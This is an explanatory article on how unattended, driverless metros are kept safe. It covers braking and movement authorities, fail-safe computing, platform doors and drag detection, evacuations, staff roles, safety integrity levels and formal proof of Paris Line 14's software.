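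The guaranteed braking rate is also pessimistic. It is the lowest rate the railway can rely on with one credible failure, typically the loss of the brakes on one bogie (a set of wheels) of the shortest train allowed. The rate depends too on how well the wheels grip the rails. Rail Engineer gives a typical minimum coefficient of adhesion of 0.1 to 0.14, which limits braking to roughly 1.0 to 1.4 m/s². Rails in tunnels usually provide this much grip easily, but outdoors the grip can fall well below it, so "guaranteed" is slightly misleading. Operators of open-air lines often make trains brake more gently in ordinary service, perhaps at 0.4 m/s² instead of 0.8, to reduce the chance of needing the emergency brake on a slippery rail. A tunnel therefore makes stopping distances more predictable, as well as keeping people off the track.

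Engineers repeat the full calculation every 2 to 10 m along the line and for a range of speeds at each point. At 2 m intervals, a 10 km line has 5,000 points in each direction. A slow train sometimes stops further along the track than a fast one, because it crosses the curve much closer to the end of its authority and so starts braking later.

ATO keeps the train's speed below the curve. If the train exceeds it, ATP cuts the motors and applies the emergency brake. The railway has allowed for the extra speed the train could gain before the brakes take hold.

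If our train is 100 m long, the front of the next train must stay about 401 m behind its front, a distance that takes 18 seconds to cover at 80 km/h. That would allow about 200 trains an hour, far more than any metro runs. Station stops set a lower limit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each train brakes into a station at 0.8 m/s², waits for 30 seconds and leaves at 1.0 m/s². It spends about 28 seconds braking, 30 standing and 14 pulling its full length clear of the place where it stopped. The next train cannot approach unhindered until that space is free, so it has to follow about 72 seconds behind. This is close to the 86 seconds that Cohen and colleagues found on the busiest automated lines, and Vancouver's SkyTrain was designed for 60 seconds.

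### When the messages stop

A movement authority is useful only if the train can keep receiving new ones. *Performance Evaluation of Train Moving-Block Control* (Neglia, Alouf and colleagues, 2016) describes how this works on metros equipped by the manufacturer Alstom. The train reports its position every 675 milliseconds over two separate radio networks and starts a timer for each report. The zone controller calculates in cycles of 378 milliseconds, so a report may have to wait for the next cycle. A new authority usually reaches the train 0.6 to 1.2 seconds after the report, mostly because of waiting and processing. If the authority arrives in time, the train cancels the timer for that report and any earlier ones. If a timer runs out, the train applies its emergency brake.

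When the radio link drops, a train usually still has a safe distance ahead of it. Its last movement authority ends at a fixed place on the track, and the train ahead has normally moved further away since. But the zone controller can no longer shorten that authority if something goes wrong, so the train can rely on it for only a few seconds. With a timer of 5.5 seconds, one of the values that Neglia and colleagues tested, a train at 80 km/h would travel 122 m before it began to brake.

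A shorter timer limits that distance but causes more needless emergency stops, which can throw passengers off balance, block the trains behind and leave people stuck in tunnels. Sending every message twice makes failures much rarer. If each radio loses 5% of its messages independently, only about 0.5% of exchanges fail. But a 2.5-second timer leaves time for only two or three exchanges. In simulations by Neglia and colleagues, needless stops continued at that setting even as random message loss was reduced towards zero, because the radios at the front and back of the train sometimes switched to new access points at almost the same moment and both lost their messages. Placing the access points more carefully would reduce the problem.

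The same trade-off affects main lines. Neglia and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that radio links that barely met Europe's official requirements for main-line moving blocks could trigger a needless emergency stop every 30 minutes.

### Hardware that fails towards a stop

Railway engineers design safety equipment to be fail-safe, which means that a failure should leave the train in a safe state, usually standing still. An energised circuit therefore holds the emergency brakes off, and they come on when the current stops. A cut wire, a dead battery or a failed computer stops the train without anyone sending a command. A car's foot brake, by contrast, does nothing until someone presses it.

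A computer is harder to make fail-safe because a faulty processor can keep running and produce a wrong answer. It might calculate that a train has 1,200 m of clear track when it has only 200 m.

One way to guard against a faulty processor is to have several processors make the same calculation and compare the results. In a two-out-of-three system, an instruction takes effect only if at least two of the three agree, so the train can keep running when one is faulty. If no two agree, the outputs switch to their safe setting and the train stops. Alstom's controllers use voting of this general kind, and they work in fixed cycles partly to keep their processors in step.

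RATP took a different approach in the 1980s with the coded processor, which it used on the RER A, a busy regional line through Paris. Chartier calls this the first safety-critical computing system in railways. Each value the computer handles carries a code that changes predictably with every operation. If the computer adds when it should subtract, picks up the wrong variable or reuses an old value from memory, the code will be incorrect. Separate hardware compares the final code with one that engineers calculated in advance, and forces the outputs to their safe setting if the two don't match. The check also catches errors introduced by the compiler, the program that translates the source code for the machine.

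Chartier gives a theoretical error rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour when the link between train and track is included, and 10⁻¹² per hour for the coded processor alone. The first rate is equivalent to one error in about 114,000 years of continuous running. No railway could confirm a rate that low by experience, so the figure rests on the analysis of the code.

Neither method protects against a mistake in the program itself. Three processors running the same faulty program will all produce the same wrong answer, and a coded processor will faithfully carry out the mistake. According to Le Rail, the coded processor ensures that the machine follows its source code, while a separate method, mathematical proof, protects the source code from design and coding errors.

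### Why the driving software can be ordinary

This level of care is expensive, so railways try to apply it to as little software as possible. ATO has to keep to the timetable, save energy, give passengers a smooth ride and stop level with the platform doors, and a supplier may want to adjust it often. ATP has a narrower job, and if it always stops the train in time, ATO cannot cause a collision by driving too fast or too far.

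The analysis of Octys depends on this separation. Déharbe and colleagues assumed that a train would stop before the end of its authority, but made no assumption about how ATO would drive it. In their model, a train may accelerate at any moment unless its emergency brake is on. The argument therefore holds whether good software, bad software or a person in the cab drives the train. A supplier can rewrite ATO without repeating this part of the safety analysis, provided the new version can't interfere with ATP.

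Errors in the driving software mostly affect service and comfort. They can make trains run late or overshoot platforms, and can trigger emergency braking that knocks over standing passengers. The same applies to automatic train supervision, the timetable software. It can request an unsuitable route and delay half the line, but the interlocking will not set a route that conflicts with another train's.

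The separation is less complete where ATP and ATO use the same information. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* lists configuration data, along with equipment and radio links, among the things safe movement depends on. If the stored map showed a steep downhill section as level, ATO would brake too late and ATP would underestimate the distance needed to stop. The railway has to check such data as carefully as the protection software.

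### What makes the problem tractable

A train can move only forwards or backwards along its track, so automatic train protection (ATP) doesn't have to choose a path, and the danger from another train on the same line depends mainly on the distance between them. Déharbe and colleagues based their safety argument on this, defining a protection zone around each train as the stretch of track within which its brakes are guaranteed to keep it. If every zone stays free of other trains and unlocked points, the trains are safe from colliding with each other and from derailing at the points. The argument does not depend on the layout of a particular line.

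Every other train also reports to the same system or is detected by equipment on the track. The zone controller sets how far the train ahead may go, so it doesn't have to predict whether that train will turn or give way. This does not help with a person or a fallen branch on the line, because the controller receives no report of either.

A train, unlike an aircraft in flight, can nearly always stop safely, so the system usually doesn't have to identify a fault before acting. Chartier describes the main safety measure in railway signalling as stopping all trains and cutting the power that drives them. Designers can therefore use the same response for a lost message, a disagreement between processors and an impossible position report.

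Stopping has its own risks. Rumsey, Colangelo and colleagues (2013), in *An Assessment of the Business Case for Communications-Based Train Control*, point out that passengers stranded between stations may climb down onto the track, where they can fall, touch a live rail or step in front of another train. Staff may then have to move trains in degraded mode, with some automatic protection lost and only procedures to prevent a collision. Rumsey and colleagues therefore treat reliability as a safety measure in itself. A train should also avoid stopping in some places, such as a crossover between two tracks. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, it should usually continue to the next station, where passengers can get out.

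## Who watches the track, the doors and the passengers when there is no driver?

Automatic train protection (ATP) does not detect a bag strap shut in a door or a person who has fallen from a platform. Without a driver to notice such things, an operator has to rely on barriers, sensors, rules and staff elsewhere on the line.

### Keeping people and objects off the track

Designers rely on barriers as far as they can, because a train that detects an obstacle may not be able to stop in time. A train may need about 300 m to stop from 80 km/h, and in a curved tunnel neither a driver nor a sensor at the front can see that far.

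The IEC's safety standard for driverless lines, IEC 62267, lists physical barriers along the track and beside bridges, controlled-access doors at the ends of platforms, and devices that detect anyone going from a station onto the track beyond it. The Office of Rail and Road also expects the system to alert controllers and record the time whenever someone uses an official entrance to the track.

Platforms are the widest openings onto the track, and screen doors close them very effectively. STRMTG (2020), an annual report by the French state's technical service for guided transport, recorded 5,431 intrusions onto metro and regional express tracks without platform doors in 2019, and 24 onto tracks with them. STRMTG (2021) recorded 4,340 and 24 for 2020. These are totals rather than rates, and only ten lines had doors. But those ten include the busy Paris Line 1, so lighter traffic can't explain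 a difference of about 200 to 1.

Detectors on the train offer much weaker protection. In the Office of Rail and Road's *Responses to ORR's January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles*, the British rail safety body RSSB wrote that the only on-board detectors it knew of apply the brakes after the train has hit something, when the obstacle pushes back a guard at the front or lifts a wheel. By then the train has probably derailed, and braking can only limit the damage. Nuremberg's trains carry a bracket of this kind just above the track. It detects that the train has struck something but can't identify the object, so a person still has to find out what it was.

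Sensors beside the track can give an earlier warning. Railways install them where things are likely to fall, such as at tunnel mouths, under bridges and in deep cuttings. RSSB complained that they often give false alarms, for instance when a pigeon sets them off, and warned that this unreliability also affects safety. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but increase the risk of missing a small child.

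Operating rules cover some of what the sensors miss. In Britain, if a line has had no unattended service for more than 24 hours, the operator must check that it is clear by sending another train, such as an empty one, over its whole length before an unattended train carries passengers on it. An empty train must also check any section that has been closed for repairs. If the checking train runs automatically, it must run slowly enough to stop short of anything its sensors detect. RSSB asked whether severe weather should also trigger a check, but the published rule lists only closures, repairs and incidents.

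Controllers in Lyon can inspect the track of Line D through live cameras on its trains. According to Genetec, which supplies the video software, the operator previously had to send teams to inspect the track at regular intervals, which took a lot of time and gave patchy results.

### What a closed door can hide

A door can pass the closed-and-locked check before departure with something thin still caught in it. Lyon's train doors detect obstacles thicker than 30 mm, so they should reopen for an arm but may close on the strap of a bag. Closing the doors harder could hurt someone, and it would not solve the problem because their rubber edges fold around a strap.

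If a bag strap is caught in the doors, the train may set off and drag the person holding the bag. On Lyon's Lines A and C, the driver watches for this. Lines B and D have no drivers or platform doors, and use the system described in RATP Dev's *Présentation et REX sur la fonction d'anti-entraînement sur le métro de Lyon* (2025). A pressure-sensitive strip runs along the edge of each door leaf. Pulling on a trapped strap raises the strip's electrical resistance, which triggers the emergency brake. The system works from the moment the doors lock until the train has left the station. After an emergency stop, someone must check the platform, in person or by camera, before a controller sends the command to restart.

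The first version of the Line B doors had a strip on only one of the two leaves. It complied with the European standard for train doors, which tests them with a rubber strip and a car seat belt, but dragging trials in April 2021 showed that some situations did not trigger the brake. The project team devised new tests based on situations seen in service and tried them on both door designs and on the older trains of Line D. It then adopted Line D's arrangement, with a strip on each leaf, which performed well in all the tests except one with a wedding dress.

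Between 2022 and June 2025, the system on Line B activated 2,500 times, or about twice a day. In every case the cause had gone by the time the controller saw the video. Recordings showed that passengers inside the train had caught a strap or some clothing in the door and pulled it free as the train started, so the detections were real but nobody needed help. RATP Dev puts the total interruption to service at under two hours. That is less than three seconds per activation, so the figure probably counts only stoppages of the line, not short delays to individual trains.

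RATP Dev reports no case of a train dragging a passenger on Line B since 2022, and five on Line D since 2012. Typically, a passenger rushes for a closing door, ends up on the platform with a trapped bag, runs beside the train and falls. The system detected four of the five cases. It missed the fifth, in 2022, when a 60-year-old woman fell while running beside the train and freed herself by letting go of her jacket and bag. The jacket then fell onto the track and set off a separate intrusion detector.

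Screen doors keep people away from a moving train, but someone can be trapped between them and the train doors. The problem is worst at curved platforms, which are common in Paris because the metro's builders followed the streets. Le Roy and Fasquel (2025), in *Journées d'échanges tramways et métro 2025*, record how RATP's engineers dealt with such gaps on Line 4. No standard specified how wide a gap could be. The engineers decided to act where the gap in the floor reached 11 cm, about the size of a child's foot, and judged fixed measures insufficient at 15 cm. They used a rugby ball to assess the space between the train and the screen, assuming that a person could be trapped wherever the ball could lodge.

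Where the gap is too wide for fixed measures, cameras compare the space with a reference image, and the train can't leave until the system finds the space empty. If two cameras fail, the system treats the space as occupied. The function meets safety integrity level (SIL) 3, the second strictest of four classes that limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Lyon's drag detection is SIL 2. RATP has recorded no falls into the gap and nobody trapped between the doors on Line 4 since it installed them. RATP also posts staff beside the train doors at busy stations.

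Drivers do not always prevent these accidents either. According to STRMTG (2025), half of recorded incidents on French metros and regional express lines happen where the platform, train and track meet. In 2023 a passenger on Paris's RER B, which has drivers, fell into the gap and died when the train dragged them.

### Closed and open platforms

Nuremberg chose open platforms for its driverless lines because installing screen doors would have disrupted the service and drivers could not reliably stop the remaining crewed trains in line with the doors, according to Railway Technology. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, says the designers used cameras and radar at the platforms, sensors at the tunnel entrances and obstacle detectors in the track bed. If something blocks the track at a station, the system stops trains automatically and alerts the control centre. Lyon's Line D uses infrared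 beams for the same purpose, according to *Lyon Metro Ligne D*.

| | Closed platform with screen doors | Open platform with detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stumbles at the edge | The barrier prevents a fall onto the track | The detectors stop trains after the fall |
| Main danger that remains | A person trapped between the screen and the train | A fall just in front of a train, or a person dragged by a departing one |
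| Likely cause of a needless stop | A blocked or misaligned door | Litter, an animal or a dropped bag on the track |
| Crewed trains on the same line | Drivers must stop accurately at the doors | No special accuracy needed |

Unlike a driver, detectors in the track bed work when no train is near. If someone falls while the next train is still at the previous station, the system can hold the train there, whereas a driver would have to see the person first. But if the train is already arriving, the warning may come too late. A train entering a station at 50 km/h needs about 125 m to stop, assuming a two-second reaction and braking of 1.0 m/s². That is longer than many metro platforms, and only a barrier can protect someone who would otherwise fall within that distance of the train.

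It is harder to compare how often the two designs stop trains unnecessarily. Müller (2009), who was managing director of the company operating Nuremberg's first driverless line, the U3, reports 99% availability in *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around* but gives no rate of false alarms. Müller does show why even a low fault rate matters. In the U3's first 200 days, its doors opened and closed about 5.2 million times. If one cycle in 100,000 had gone wrong, the line would have had a door fault about every four days.

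The software sometimes failed to register that a door had closed, because of how the door sat against the body of the train. At the time, attendants travelled on every train and usually fixed such problems before passengers noticed. The good early figures are therefore for automatic trains with staff on board to fix faults. An unattended train with the same fault would have had to wait for a controller to release it or for someone to reach it.

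Closed platforms prevent harm better because they do not depend on detecting a person and stopping a train in time. Open platforms make more sense where old and new trains must share a line, provided the operator has enough staff to deal with the alarms. PB Consult, an engineering firm that worked on the Nuremberg project, calls detecting people on the platform tracks a critical issue there. heise's *Autonomous trains* describes several overlapping layers of platform monitoring, including staff who watch the cameras from the control centre.

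### Ways onto the track that remain

No guideway is completely closed. IEC 62267 applies only to trains on an exclusive guideway, yet it has a clause on level crossings and a diagram of a line with one. It also has clauses on flooding, foreseeable vandalism, work zones and emergency exits. Water can enter a tunnel that is closed to people, and a vandal can drop something onto the track from a bridge. An emergency exit has to open easily from the inside, so it needs protection against intruders.

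Maintenance workers have to enter the guideway, and a driverless train has no driver to see them and slow down. The Office of Rail and Road therefore expects unattended running to stop, as a rule, wherever people are working. If a team has to test a train near its members, the train must run in a restricted mode that reduces the danger to them. In a depot, staff have to keep to authorised walking routes, and before anyone boards a train, it must be secured against movement and display that it is secured. Where an operator also keeps crewed trains, a physical barrier has to separate them from the driverless ones.

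The same principles prohibit unattended running when controllers know, or have good reason to suspect, that a trespasser is on the track. The rule is sensible, but it means one person climbing a fence can stop several trains full of passengers in unexpected places.

### Alarms, fires and stalled trains

If a passenger presses an emergency alarm, the response depends on where the train is. A train standing at a platform stays there, and a train that is partly out of the station stops. If the train is between stations, the controllers direct it to the next place where staff or the emergency services can reach it, usually a station. If someone presses an alarm on a platform when no train is there, the next train must enter slowly enough to stop short of an obstruction.

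In each case, the view from the nearest camera should appear automatically on a controller's screen. Passengers must also be able to speak to a controller from every carriage, and an intercom fault counts as a safety-critical failure that the train reports automatically. If power is lost, the system must keep working for as long as the worst incident the operator can foresee. These requirements compensate for not having a driver who can walk through the train and tell people what is happening.

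A burning train should normally carry on to the next station. If the line is on fire, controllers have to keep trains out of the affected area unless an authorised person decides it is safe to pass. Smoke detectors and cameras inform these decisions, but even with them a controller may not be able to tell whether a smell of burning comes from a motor or from something harmless outside.

Passengers who leave a stalled train by themselves are the hardest case, because they are already inside the barriers that protect the track. Operators call this a spontaneous evacuation, and in August 2025 UITP published a collection of its members' experiences with it on GoA4 lines. France averaged 40 evacuations a year between stations over the past decade, and the number has been rising, according to STRMTG's *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025).

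A typical case starts when a fault stops a train in a tunnel. After ten or fifteen minutes, a passenger feels ill or panics and pulls the evacuation handle. *Gestion de l'évacuation passagers* (Kircher and Vaucher De La Croix, 2025), a presentation from the manufacturer Siemens, treats the evacuation as irreversible from that point. The system stops the trains in the area, cuts the power there and unlocks the doors of the first train. This protects people who climb down onto the track, but it also strands the passengers of the other trains, who may then pull their own handles.

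Pulling one emergency handle can therefore lead to the evacuation of several trains. Between 2016 and 2023, mass evacuations on Paris Lines 1, 4 and 14 and on the RER A affected up to several thousand people at a time. STRMTG expects the problem to grow as cities open more driverless lines, with stations further apart and up to 2,000 people on a train. It also says complex automatic systems frequently go into a safe stop in tunnels.

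Siemens proposes that when a passenger pulls the handle on a train stopped between stations, the doors should stay locked for a few minutes while a controller checks the cameras and speaks to the people on board. The doors would unlock when the time ran out, or immediately if the train detected a fire or lost contact with the control centre, or if the controller cancelled the delay.

This would probably prevent many needless evacuations, most of which begin because people don't know how long they will have to wait. But it also keeps passengers shut in with any danger the sensors can't detect, such as an attacker, unless the controller recognises it and acts. A single short delay seems easier to justify than the optional feature that would let the controller extend it several times, because extensions make passengers' escape depend more on the judgement of someone who isn't there.

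Of STRMTG's 19 sheets of good practice on mass evacuations, twelve cover preventing them, five cover managing them, and two cover limiting their effects and learning from them. In Britain, operators need a plan with timings for every part of the line, and it has to be at least as effective as having staff on board. Few operators could meet that test in a long tunnel with announcements alone, so most would also need people near enough to reach the train.

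Once the passengers are out, someone has to move the train. A qualified person can drive it from a console on board, a controller with a clear view of the track can drive it remotely from the control room, or another train can push or pull it. The first two methods have a fixed speed limit.

### The staff who remain

Staff on an unattended line spend much of their time on cases the automatic systems can't resolve. In Nuremberg, controllers handle medical emergencies and release doors that the computer does not clear. In Lyon, if a controller sees on video that a passenger has been dragged, a roving member of staff goes to the platform. The controller watches the train leave when the incident is over. If the drag detection on a door fails, the train may stay in service until it returns to the depot, as long as the control system identifies the faulty door and staff lock it. Otherwise, staff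 must empty and withdraw the train.

Staff get little practice at some of this work because it is rare. RSSB pointed out that an employee who drives a failed train by sight must maintain both the skill and their knowledge of the route while seldom using either. Degraded mode can also remove protection just when that employee needs it. When a Lyon train runs manually, for example, its driver is responsible for checking that nobody is caught in the doors.

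Frequent alarms also make it hard for controllers to stay alert. A controller on Lyon's Line B who has checked the cameras hundreds of times and always found an empty platform will expect to find one again. None of 2,500 alarms has involved a passenger lying beside the train, but the next one may, so the check is still necessary. In a large incident, the difficulty is instead that alarms from several trains arrive together. STRMTG mentions such an "avalanche" when describing mass evacuations, and it includes choosing an incident leader and ordering tasks among the human factors that operators must consider.

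ASLEF, the British train drivers' union, raised the same concern in its reply to the Office of Rail and Road. It warned that controllers would have to respond to incidents, drive trains remotely and assess faults across the network at the same time. It also wanted someone to inspect the platform in person after an obstacle alarm, since cameras have blind spots. The union has an interest in keeping drivers, but both points are reasonable. An operator can address the first by having enough controllers for its worst hour, though they will have little to do on most days. Inspecting the platform in person gives a more certain check than cameras but delays the restart.

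Training helps with both. UITP's *Trial Runs Criteria for Automated Metro Lines* (2023) recommends using the trial runs before opening to check that staff can run the line in normal, fallback and emergency conditions. Staff will be well practised when the line opens, but keeping them so after five quiet years requires regular exercises, which take up night hours that maintenance crews also need.

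Controllers can only take over duties that somebody has identified. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2011) reports three related studies of what drivers did on the Helsinki metro when the city was planning to automate it. Besides moving the train and working the doors, drivers anticipated, interpreted and reacted to events around them, and they were an important link between the other people who keep the metro running. The researchers warned that automation could reduce the quality of service and raise safety problems if nobody took over these roles.

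According to RSSB's reply, some unattended lines have developed serious cracks in their rails because every train brakes and accelerates at exactly the same places. Human drivers vary these points slightly without meaning to, which spreads the wear. A driver may also feel a rough patch of track and report it. An unattended line loses both benefits, and its operator has to replace them with inspections or sensors on the train.

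Karvonen and colleagues studied drivers' work on a crewed metro, so their findings show which duties a designer should look for, but not how often a driverless line fails to cover them. No such evidence came from Helsinki because its automation project failed. The city's transport operator, Kaupunkiliikenne, still recruits and trains metro drivers.

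## How is an unattended metro shown to be safe before it opens?

Before an unattended metro opens, its transport authority must convince a safety regulator that the remaining risks are tolerable. The authority relies mainly on analysis, because the most serious failures should be too rare for any test programme to reveal. Engineers describe the railway, work out what could go wrong, set limits on how often each dangerous failure may happen, and gather evidence that the design stays within those limits. They present the result as a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

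### Listing the hazards

The work starts with a system definition, which sets out the stations, trains and track, where the system ends, and its operating conditions, such as top speed. It also identifies the people to protect, who under IEC 62267 are passengers, staff, outside emergency services and the public. Later evidence applies only to the railway as defined, so longer trains or a new station may mean repeating part of the analysis.

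The next step is the hazard analysis. Engineers usually start from technical report 62267-2, a general analysis for driverless lines that the IEC published in 2011, based on experience in North America, Europe and Asia. It breaks the path to an accident into five elements. The table applies them to the bag straps that catch in Lyon's train doors.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A train can leave with something caught in its doors |
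| Cause | The strap is too thin for the doors' obstacle detectors |
| Trigger | The train departs while someone on the platform is still holding the bag |
| Hazardous situation | The moving train pulls that person along |
| Accident | The person falls and is injured |

Breaking an accident down like this helps engineers see where they could prevent it. More sensitive door edges would remove the cause, and an employee on the platform could hold the train before it departs. Lyon's drag detection acts only once the train is pulling someone.

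The transport authority and the regulator still have to analyse their own line and choose its safeguards, as they do under IEC 62267 itself. They may decide that a risk is tolerable without a safeguard.

### Deciding how much risk to accept

IEC 62267 leaves the acceptable level of risk to each country and gives two principles as examples. GAME, from the French *globalement au moins équivalent*, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. ALARP, a British principle, requires an operator to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

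In an invented example, a line with drivers has two deaths a year from falls at the platform edge and 0.1 from its doors. Its driverless replacement, with platform screen doors, is expected to have 0.1 from falls and 0.3 from people trapped between the screen doors and the train. The new line passes under GAME because total deaths drop from 2.1 to 0.4 a year, even though deaths from the doors triple. Under ALARP, the operator would also have to consider sensors in the gap. If they cost €3 million over 30 years and prevented 0.2 deaths a year, they would save six lives at €500,000 each, and the operator would have to install them.

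GAME is simpler to apply, but it needs a suitable system to compare with. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a rule that a new computer must not make things worse is often ambiguous. For example, the effect of a warning alarm on risk depends on how often it misses a danger, how often it sounds for nothing and how well the operators are trained, so a new alarm is easy to compare with the old one only if the two behave almost identically. An unattended line handles some dangers better than a driver would and others worse, so someone has to weigh these differences.

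### From tolerable risk to integrity level

Engineers convert the accepted risk into a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which a given dangerous failure is acceptable. For example, a failure might let a train run past the end of its movement authority. On a line with 50 trains, each running 20 hours a day, the fleet runs 365,000 train-hours a year. The other figures in this example are again invented.

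| Assumption | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| The authority accepts one death in 100 years from such failures, and a collision kills five people on average | One collision in 500 years |
| The fleet runs 365,000 train-hours a year | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per train-hour |
| One failure in five leads to a collision | A tolerable hazard rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per train-hour |
| Any of five functions could cause the failure by itself | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for each function |

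The last figure determines the safety integrity level (SIL) of each function. SIL 4, the strictest, covers dangerous failure rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ an hour, so all five functions need SIL 4. If only one failure in twenty led to a collision, each function could fail at 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ an hour and SIL 3 would be enough. The required SIL can therefore depend on a rough judgement about how often a runaway train would hit another.

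The next table shows what each level would mean for our fleet if every train carried one unit that only just met that level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures across the fleet, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 274 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 27 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100 days |

For electronic hardware, engineers can calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components. Software doesn't wear out. It fails only because of mistakes in its design, which engineers can't predict from component data. For software, a SIL is therefore mainly a set of development practices that become more demanding at each level.

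Good practices make mistakes less likely, but nobody knows by how much. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call it "astonishing" that engineers still disagree about what following the practices for a given SIL proves. They are discussing IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, but the railway levels come from the same tradition. A SIL 4 certificate for software is better read as evidence of careful development than as a measured failure rate.

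### The safety case, the assessor and the trial runs

Suppliers usually build a safety case in layers. One covers a product, such as a safety computer, another a control system for many lines, and a third the particular line with its gradients, trains and stored map. A supplier can reuse the cases for its computer and control system in the next city but has to write a new one for the line. Each case also imposes conditions on its users. For example, if the braking calculation assumes a certain grip on the rails, the operator has to maintain that grip.

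An independent assessor, who has not worked on the design, then examines the argument and the evidence. Under IEC 62267, the assessor or the regulator can add requirements for a particular line.

Trial running comes near the end, with trains following the real timetable but carrying no passengers. It is good at exposing common faults. In 90 days, our 50 trains would run 90,000 train-hours and, at 30 stops an hour, make 2.7 million stops. A door fault with a rate of one in 100,000 stops would appear about 27 times, but a dangerous failure at the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ an hour would have less than one chance in a thousand of appearing.

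Finally, the regulator decides whether the line may open and on what conditions. Once it consents, the operator may run trains unattended but doesn't have to start immediately. The reported clearance of Kolkata's Green Line is an example.

### Why trial running can't prove the failure rate

We can work out how long a trial would have to be. If dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

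P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

When λ equals 3/T, this chance is about 5%, so after T hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T. To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ an hour, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take our fleet some 8,200 years. Showing that it is below even the upper limit of SIL 4 would take about 820 years. For the upper limits of the other levels, it would take 82 years for SIL 3, about eight years for SIL 2, and ten months for SIL 1.

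Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer knows only that a system has run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is even. After a year without a dangerous failure, this observer should still put the probability of one in the following year at one half. The safety case has to supply other reasons for any greater confidence.

Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

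They also considered whether finding and fixing mistakes would help, by extending the trend of improvement in six experimental programs until it reached the required reliability. Finding the last mistake alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. The worst mistakes tend to show up early, so each later mistake takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini found this in tests of a command and control system, where almost 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. A correction can also introduce a new and worse mistake.

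Pooling the records of many metros would help more than any single trial. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that one Alstom control system equips more than 100 metros. If 100 lines each ran a fleet like ours, they would accumulate enough hours to support 10⁻⁸ in about eight years and 10⁻⁹ in 82. But this evidence would arrive after passengers had taken the risk, and it would count fully only if every line ran the same software in similar conditions. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. By their figures, if a method had worked on all of a supplier's 20 previous lines, an observer relying on that record alone would still put the chance of it falling short on the next at about 5%.

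Simulation is a more recent approach. A thousand machines, each simulating the railway a thousand times faster than real time, could get through 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests could still miss a failure, because the simulation might leave out its cause or the program that checks the answers might not recognise a wrong one.

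### Why several programs are not enough

If one program can't be shown to be reliable enough, an engineer might have three teams write separate programs and let the programs vote. Butler and Finelli work through a case in which each program is wrong once in a million runs and the three vote once a second. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together about 10⁻⁸ times an hour, close to the SIL 4 limit. If they tend to be wrong on the same inputs, the rate could be about a million times higher, as high as 10⁻² an hour.

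Experiments suggest that errors in separately written programs are not independent. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder to handle than others, and an input that one team's program gets wrong is more likely to make another's fail.

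Testing can reveal that two programs sometimes fail together, but it can't rule this out. If they failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no shared failures. An engineer might then conclude that the programs fail independently and claim a reliability hundreds of times too high.

Railways avoid part of the problem by keeping the safety-critical part of the system small. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs, small changes to proven ones, and the separation of safety functions from everything else, much as railways separate train protection from driving. They also suggest arranging a system's surroundings so that its software does not have to be extraordinarily reliable. At the time, British nuclear guidelines never assumed that such software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other protection as well. *Design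 for validation* also recommends designs whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

### What engineers proved about Paris Line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 with safety software that engineers had checked by mathematical proof. They used the B method, which RATP promoted and supported. Leuschel (2024) says in *Programming in B* that the method had its first industrial use on this line. In B, engineers use logic and sets to describe what a program must do. They then add detail in steps, proving that each step agrees with the one before, until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code.

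A much simplified example shows what such a proof involves. Let *occupied* be the set of track blocks with a train or an obstacle in them, and *authorised* the set of blocks that one train may enter. The safety condition is

authorised ∩ occupied = ∅

which means that no block belongs to both sets. At the start *authorised* is empty, so the condition holds. Now suppose that the program adds a block b to the train's authority, but only if b is not in *occupied*. If the condition held before, it must still hold afterwards, because the only new member of *authorised* is a free block. The program also needs an operation for another train entering a block, and engineers have to prove that this preserves the condition too. If a programmer forgot to check that b was free, the proof would fail.

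A tool generates these statements automatically. According to *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020), they cover whether the conditions are consistent, whether they hold when the program starts and whether every operation preserves them. The proof covers every combination of free and occupied blocks, while a test tries one at a time. Fifty blocks have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

The Line 14 project contained more than 110,000 lines of B, from which the tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety systems. Lecomte and colleagues report that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in later tests or in service. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports that the safety software was still at version 1.0 in 2007.

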